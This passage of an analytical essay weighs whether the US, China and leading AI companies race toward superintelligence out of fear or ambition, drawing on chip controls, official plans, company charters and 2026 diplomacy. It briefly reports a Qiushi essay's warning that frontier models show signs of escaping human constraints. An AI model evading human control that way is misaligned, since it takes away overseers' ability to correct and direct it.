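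In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defends the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He also says that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy, that China has ordered few of them while it develops its own, and that Chinese chips are probably many years behind. A government frightened by such models would see good reason to hurry, but it could relax if it believed Chinese chips were that far behind.

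Some advocates of an American lead say they would use it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would want to slow down. They note that the administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A leader's willingness to use its lead for safety would be good evidence of a defensive motive, but only if that leader believed there was a danger to address.

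Scholars had called the United States revisionist before AI became central to its policy. In *The Plot Against American Foreign Policy*, John Ikenberry (2017) argued that Trump was a revisionist because he was undermining the trade, alliances and institutions that earlier American governments had built. His administration's stated aim of unchallenged dominance is stronger evidence for this view than his rejection of global AI rules, since few such rules exist for him to overturn. That aim is at least positionalist, in Cooley and colleagues' terms, because achieving it would give the United States more power than it has now.

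### China

China's official aims are ambitious too. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. This is a plan for economic growth, and a government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the whole competition would have little reason to set adoption targets.

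In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. This appears to be what Cooley and colleagues call a reformist aim, because it would change the rules of AI without directly changing the distribution of power. However, a country that is behind benefits from any rule that slows the leader, so the proposal is weak evidence of China's aims. Xi's appeals for cooperation are weak evidence for the same reason. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, but the leader of a country that is behind could say this out of either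 fear or ambition.

Warnings to a domestic audience are somewhat harder to dismiss. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so it would be an odd place for an essay meant only to impress foreigners, although its editors know that foreign analysts read it too.

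Domestic regulation is another kind of evidence, because it restricts China's own companies. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). If officials enforce the standards on the most advanced models, Chinese companies will have to move somewhat more slowly. But a government that wants to dominate others also wants to control its own AI, and China's government has long regulated technology to protect its hold on power. The announcement is therefore better evidence of how China views the danger than of what it would do with a safe and powerful system.

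Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence, and that the American and Chinese projects lack the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that American companies, officials and commentators have created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and his co-authors compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

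Their case depends partly on the absence of evidence that China is racing, which is less reassuring when a government is secretive. Some Chinese companies also have larger ambitions than their government's plans suggest. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Still, the lack of visible racing matters. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans continue to act as though it already is.

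China has ordered few H200 chips, but its motive is hard to infer. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably buy every good chip it could get. But China may be accepting a delay now to end its dependence on American suppliers, either because it fears another embargo or because it wants to be free to challenge the United States later. Barnhart's account of Japanese officers who wanted their own raw materials raises the same difficulty, because a state may seek self-sufficiency out of fear or ambition.

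The wider debate over China's intentions has lasted for decades. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003) examined China's record in international institutions and found no clear case that it was trying to overturn them. The first Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy called China a revisionist power. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) used Communist Party texts to argue that Beijing has a long-term strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally.

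*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) uses a similar kind of evidence but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that China is a status-quo power with limited aims, concerned mainly with its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. The paper examines 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and traces how officials used phrases such as "struggle" and "the East is rising, the West is declining".

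One of those aims is control of Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it sees unification as defending the status quo, while Taiwan and the United States would see a forced takeover as overturning it. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even if China's aims are as limited as Kang and colleagues describe, it could still value AI as a way to win a war over the island. It would then be closer to Schweller's jackal, whose ambitions others can satisfy or deter, than to his wolf.

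### The companies

Leaders of AI companies usually give one of three reasons for building a technology they consider dangerous: a worse company or country would otherwise build it, they have a business to run, or AI could make the world far better.

The fear of a worse rival was present when OpenAI began. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public in their later legal dispute, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic argued similarly in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders. Someone who holds this view believes the status quo cannot be kept and sees winning or losing the race as the only possible outcomes.

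In the race models, someone can be a revisionist because they hope to improve the world, without any wish to dominate it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Anyone who expects that has a large G. But many of the same cures would arrive if another careful company won. Suppose a founder values their own safe success at 50 and a rival's at 40, so L is −40. If D is 100, the founder's enmity is 10/150, or about 0.07, which is lower than the status-quo player's 0.11. Such a founder would reject a permanent ban but have little reason to cut safety to beat a careful rival.

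Helping a competitor would therefore be good evidence of this benevolent kind of ambition. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. But OpenAI has competed hard with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both say they put great weight on safety. Under the charter, OpenAI judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to deserve help, so a company that wanted to win for its own sake could have made the same promise.

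Anthropic has a mixed record. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, kept the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use. Anthropic acted like a player that holds back until a rival moves, and it gave up an early commercial lead by waiting. But restraint in releasing a model reveals less than restraint in developing one, and Anthropic went on to compete for the most capable models.

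Amodei's plan for international politics is more ambitious than either defence or profit requires. He wants democracies to have "robust military superiority" and to share AI's benefits with countries that support their coalition, until even its adversaries find it better to stop competing. If the plan worked, those adversaries would be richer but would have accepted permanent inferiority. His stated motive is fear of authoritarian power, but a Chinese leader would have good reason to call the plan revisionist. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also combined commerce with rivalry between states. In August 2026 he stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

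In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Senior figures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. A company could make these calls from almost any motive. The moderate revisionist prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and even the strong revisionist would accept slower development if it kept its chance of winning. A company that is behind gains if the leaders pause. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. That same month he incorporated xAI, which soon began training its own.

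Profit is the least alarming of the three reasons, because governments can change what is profitable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. The scheme does not depend on peaceful intentions, but the threat of losing a market would not be enough to make a company or state comply if it values dominance above revenue.

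### Agreements that ask for little

The United States and China have talked about AI more in late 2026 than their leaders' speeches suggest. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held another dialogue around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the end of the visit, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, so the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue.

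In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. An incident channel could be useful whatever either side wants. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, misreadings do lasting damage when only one player knows about them. A channel lets each side explain an accident before the other takes it for an attack. A revisionist would also welcome a channel, since it doesn't want to fight a war by mistake.

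According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders give up little by making this promise, because even an ambitious leader wants to command his own forces. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

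The new American chip restrictions came in the same week as the summit, which shows how readily the two governments cooperate and compete at the same time. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump assuring Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, that assurance expires when either man leaves office, and a rival planning for the next decade would want to know what happens then. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

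The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is weaker evidence still, because a revisionist could sign it without giving up any of its goals. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

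The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and their absence is also hard to interpret. Washington and Beijing had already agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, so not signing doesn't show that they object to sharing such information. Google could still support restraint, since some of its senior figures had signed the statement on pacing AI research. Anthropic did sign, but this did not require Amodei to give up his hope of military superiority for democracies.

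### Motive and the perceived danger

Public evidence casts doubt on the most extreme accounts of both governments. Neither acts as if it believes the first superintelligence will decide the fate of the world within a few years. The United States has been selling chips to China, its main rival, and China has been slow to buy them. The evidence for American ambition is mostly verbal, but it includes an official goal of dominance, and China's AI plans have no equivalent. The evidence for Chinese ambition comes mostly from outside AI, especially from its stance on Taiwan. This evidence is not enough to tell with any confidence whether either government is a frightened player or a moderate revisionist.

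Sarah Kreps, in the collection she shares with Vaynman and Volpe, argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is itself the danger because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is stronger for capabilities than for intentions. Tests and product releases can show how good a rival's models are, but an open race would not show what the winner intended to do until it had won.

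The perceived danger seems to have risen, though unevenly. Several leaders of AI companies acknowledged a serious risk for years while they continued to race, and in 2026 they publicly backed a slower pace. Chinese officials can read about human extinction in the Party's theory journal. Johnson accepts the need for "some guardrails" so that AI does not run away, but Trump still dismisses the warnings. None of these political leaders has publicly given a probability, and a public warning may overstate or understate what the speaker believes. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it. However, such leaders are also less likely to prepare for losing control of it.

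Competitors' motives would be easier to infer if they thought the risk was higher. All three example players race if they think the risk is below 1 percent, so their conduct is no evidence of their type. At 5 percent, only the status-quo player would stop for a rival it trusted. Trump's refusal to accept global rules is weak evidence of ambition because he thinks the danger is imaginary. If a president took the danger seriously and could verify that China had stopped, the same refusal would be very hard to explain by fear of China.
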